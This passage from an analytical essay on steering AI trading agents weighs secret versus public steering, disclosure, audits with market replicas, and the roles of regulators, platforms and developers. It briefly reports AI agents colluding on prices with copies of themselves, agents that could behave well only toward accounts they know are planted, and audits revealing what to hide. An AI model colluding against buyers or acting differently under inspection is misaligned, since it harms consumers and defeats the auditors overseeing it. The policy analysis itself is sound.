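Secrecy can also undermine the norm. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement works only while its participants accept it. People who come to see it as illegitimate resist it, work around it or leave. The owners of selling agents could respond to a hidden scheme by moving to another platform or telling their agents to ignore the scheme's signals.

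The third premise is true of secret steering, but steering can be public. A steerer can publish the norm it wants, the lever it uses, the budget, and the date when it will stop or review the scheme. Many levers work just as well in the open. The operator's promise to compensate honest agents still protects them if everyone knows about it. Agents in a coordination game still have a reason to match an announced minority of planted agents, because a match earns points whoever the partner is.

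Some details may have to stay confidential, because an agent that knows which accounts the operator planted could behave well towards only those accounts. Tax authorities handle the same problem by publishing the rules but not whom they will inspect. An outside auditor could check the confidential details.

Publishing too much can help sellers collude. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises companies to disclose nothing about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. Dias describes proposals by the philosopher Kevin Vallier to log agents' behaviour so that agents can inspect one another and build reputations. These logs could help buyers avoid dishonest sellers, but they would also let sellers observe one another more accurately, and accurate observation is one of the conditions in Wang and Wu's theorem on collusion. Open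 logs are therefore better suited to dealings between buyers and sellers than to pricing among rivals.

An audit should test what the norm does, since a steerer's description of its aims proves little. To test a pricing norm, an auditor could copy the market, force a price cut and see whether other agents punish it. But the copies may not behave like the originals. Tran and Yu's copies agreed with the originals in 94% to 98% of responses when they ran the models themselves, but in only 23% to 45% when they used OpenAI's service, because the service made the results noisier. An auditor who cannot copy a deployed agent would need a replica of its market. Tran and Yu also acknowledge that describing an audit tells a designer what to hide.

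A law can authorise the steerer to use particular levers for a particular purpose, and give the people affected a right to appeal. The argument's conclusion would then no longer follow, because the steerer would have a public mandate and answer to a court or agency. The law would bind the steerer directly and the agents only indirectly. It would also have to be specific, because a mandate to "promote beneficial norms" would leave the choice between 10 and 9 entirely to the steerer.

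Some parties still have power in a market that nobody steers. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who ask a chatbot whether it would help them collude, are told it would not, and use it in good faith. Prices rise anyway, though no merchant intended this and the developer never set a price. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That warning may make a merchant investigate, but it does not settle who should repay a buyer. A disclosed steerer at least has a stated goal, and people can hold the steerer responsible for missing it.

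### Choosing the steerer

Regulators, platforms and developers could all do the steering, but they differ in what they can change and in what they want:

| Steerer | What it can see and change | What might distort its choice | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand records and bind every firm in its territory, but sees little of daily trading | Lobbying, and a preference for cases that are easy to prove | Courts, legislators and voters |
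| Platform | Sees every deal, and controls rankings, penalties and who meets whom | Its own fees | Regulators, and users who can leave |
| Developer | Can retrain all copies of its model, wherever they run | The wishes of paying customers, who may be sellers | Regulators, and customers who can switch |

The platform has the best information and the most tools, including ranking rules that can break up collusion. Whether it wants to use them depends partly on how it charges. With a 10% commission, the platform in the example earns 100 from 100 sales at a price of 10, but only 90 at a price of 9. It would need at least 112 buyers at the lower price to earn more. With a fixed fee, it earns the same per sale at either price and gains from any extra buyers the lower price attracts. Changing the fee could therefore help buyers more than asking the platform to act in their interest.

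Dias also reports Vallier's proposal that agents should be able to move freely between providers, so that no company can lock them in. The threat of leaving restrains a platform, but it helps whoever can leave most easily. If a platform steers prices down to 9, sellers may move to one that lets them charge 10. Buyers are protected only if enough of them would refuse to follow the sellers.

A developer has the widest reach, especially if competing sellers use the same model. In Tran and Yu's experiment, a model that learned to match a rival's price cuts could then sustain a cartel with its own copy, though nobody had trained it to collude. A developer is well placed to find such collusion before release by pairing copies of its model in test markets. But it cannot know every market its model will enter, and a change that makes agents less willing to retaliate on price might also make them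 easier to cheat in a negotiation. A mistake would also spread to every market that uses the model.

A regulator has the best claim to decide whose welfare counts, because the people affected can influence it even if they never use the platform. Its weakness is a lack of information. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, a state that relies on taxes from AI profits rather than from its citizens' work has less reason to listen to its citizens. A regulator's mandate may then remain formally democratic while its decisions serve the interests of the firms it regulates.

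The three can share the work. A legislature could name the harm to prevent, such as the punishment of sellers that cut their prices, and let the platform choose the lever. The regulator would audit the result using records and copies of the market that the platform must supply, and the developer would keep the tested version of its model available so the audit can be repeated. This is slower than letting the platform decide alone, and the regulator needs enough technical staff to challenge what the platform tells it. In return, the platform no longer decides by itself whether buyers should pay 10 or 9.
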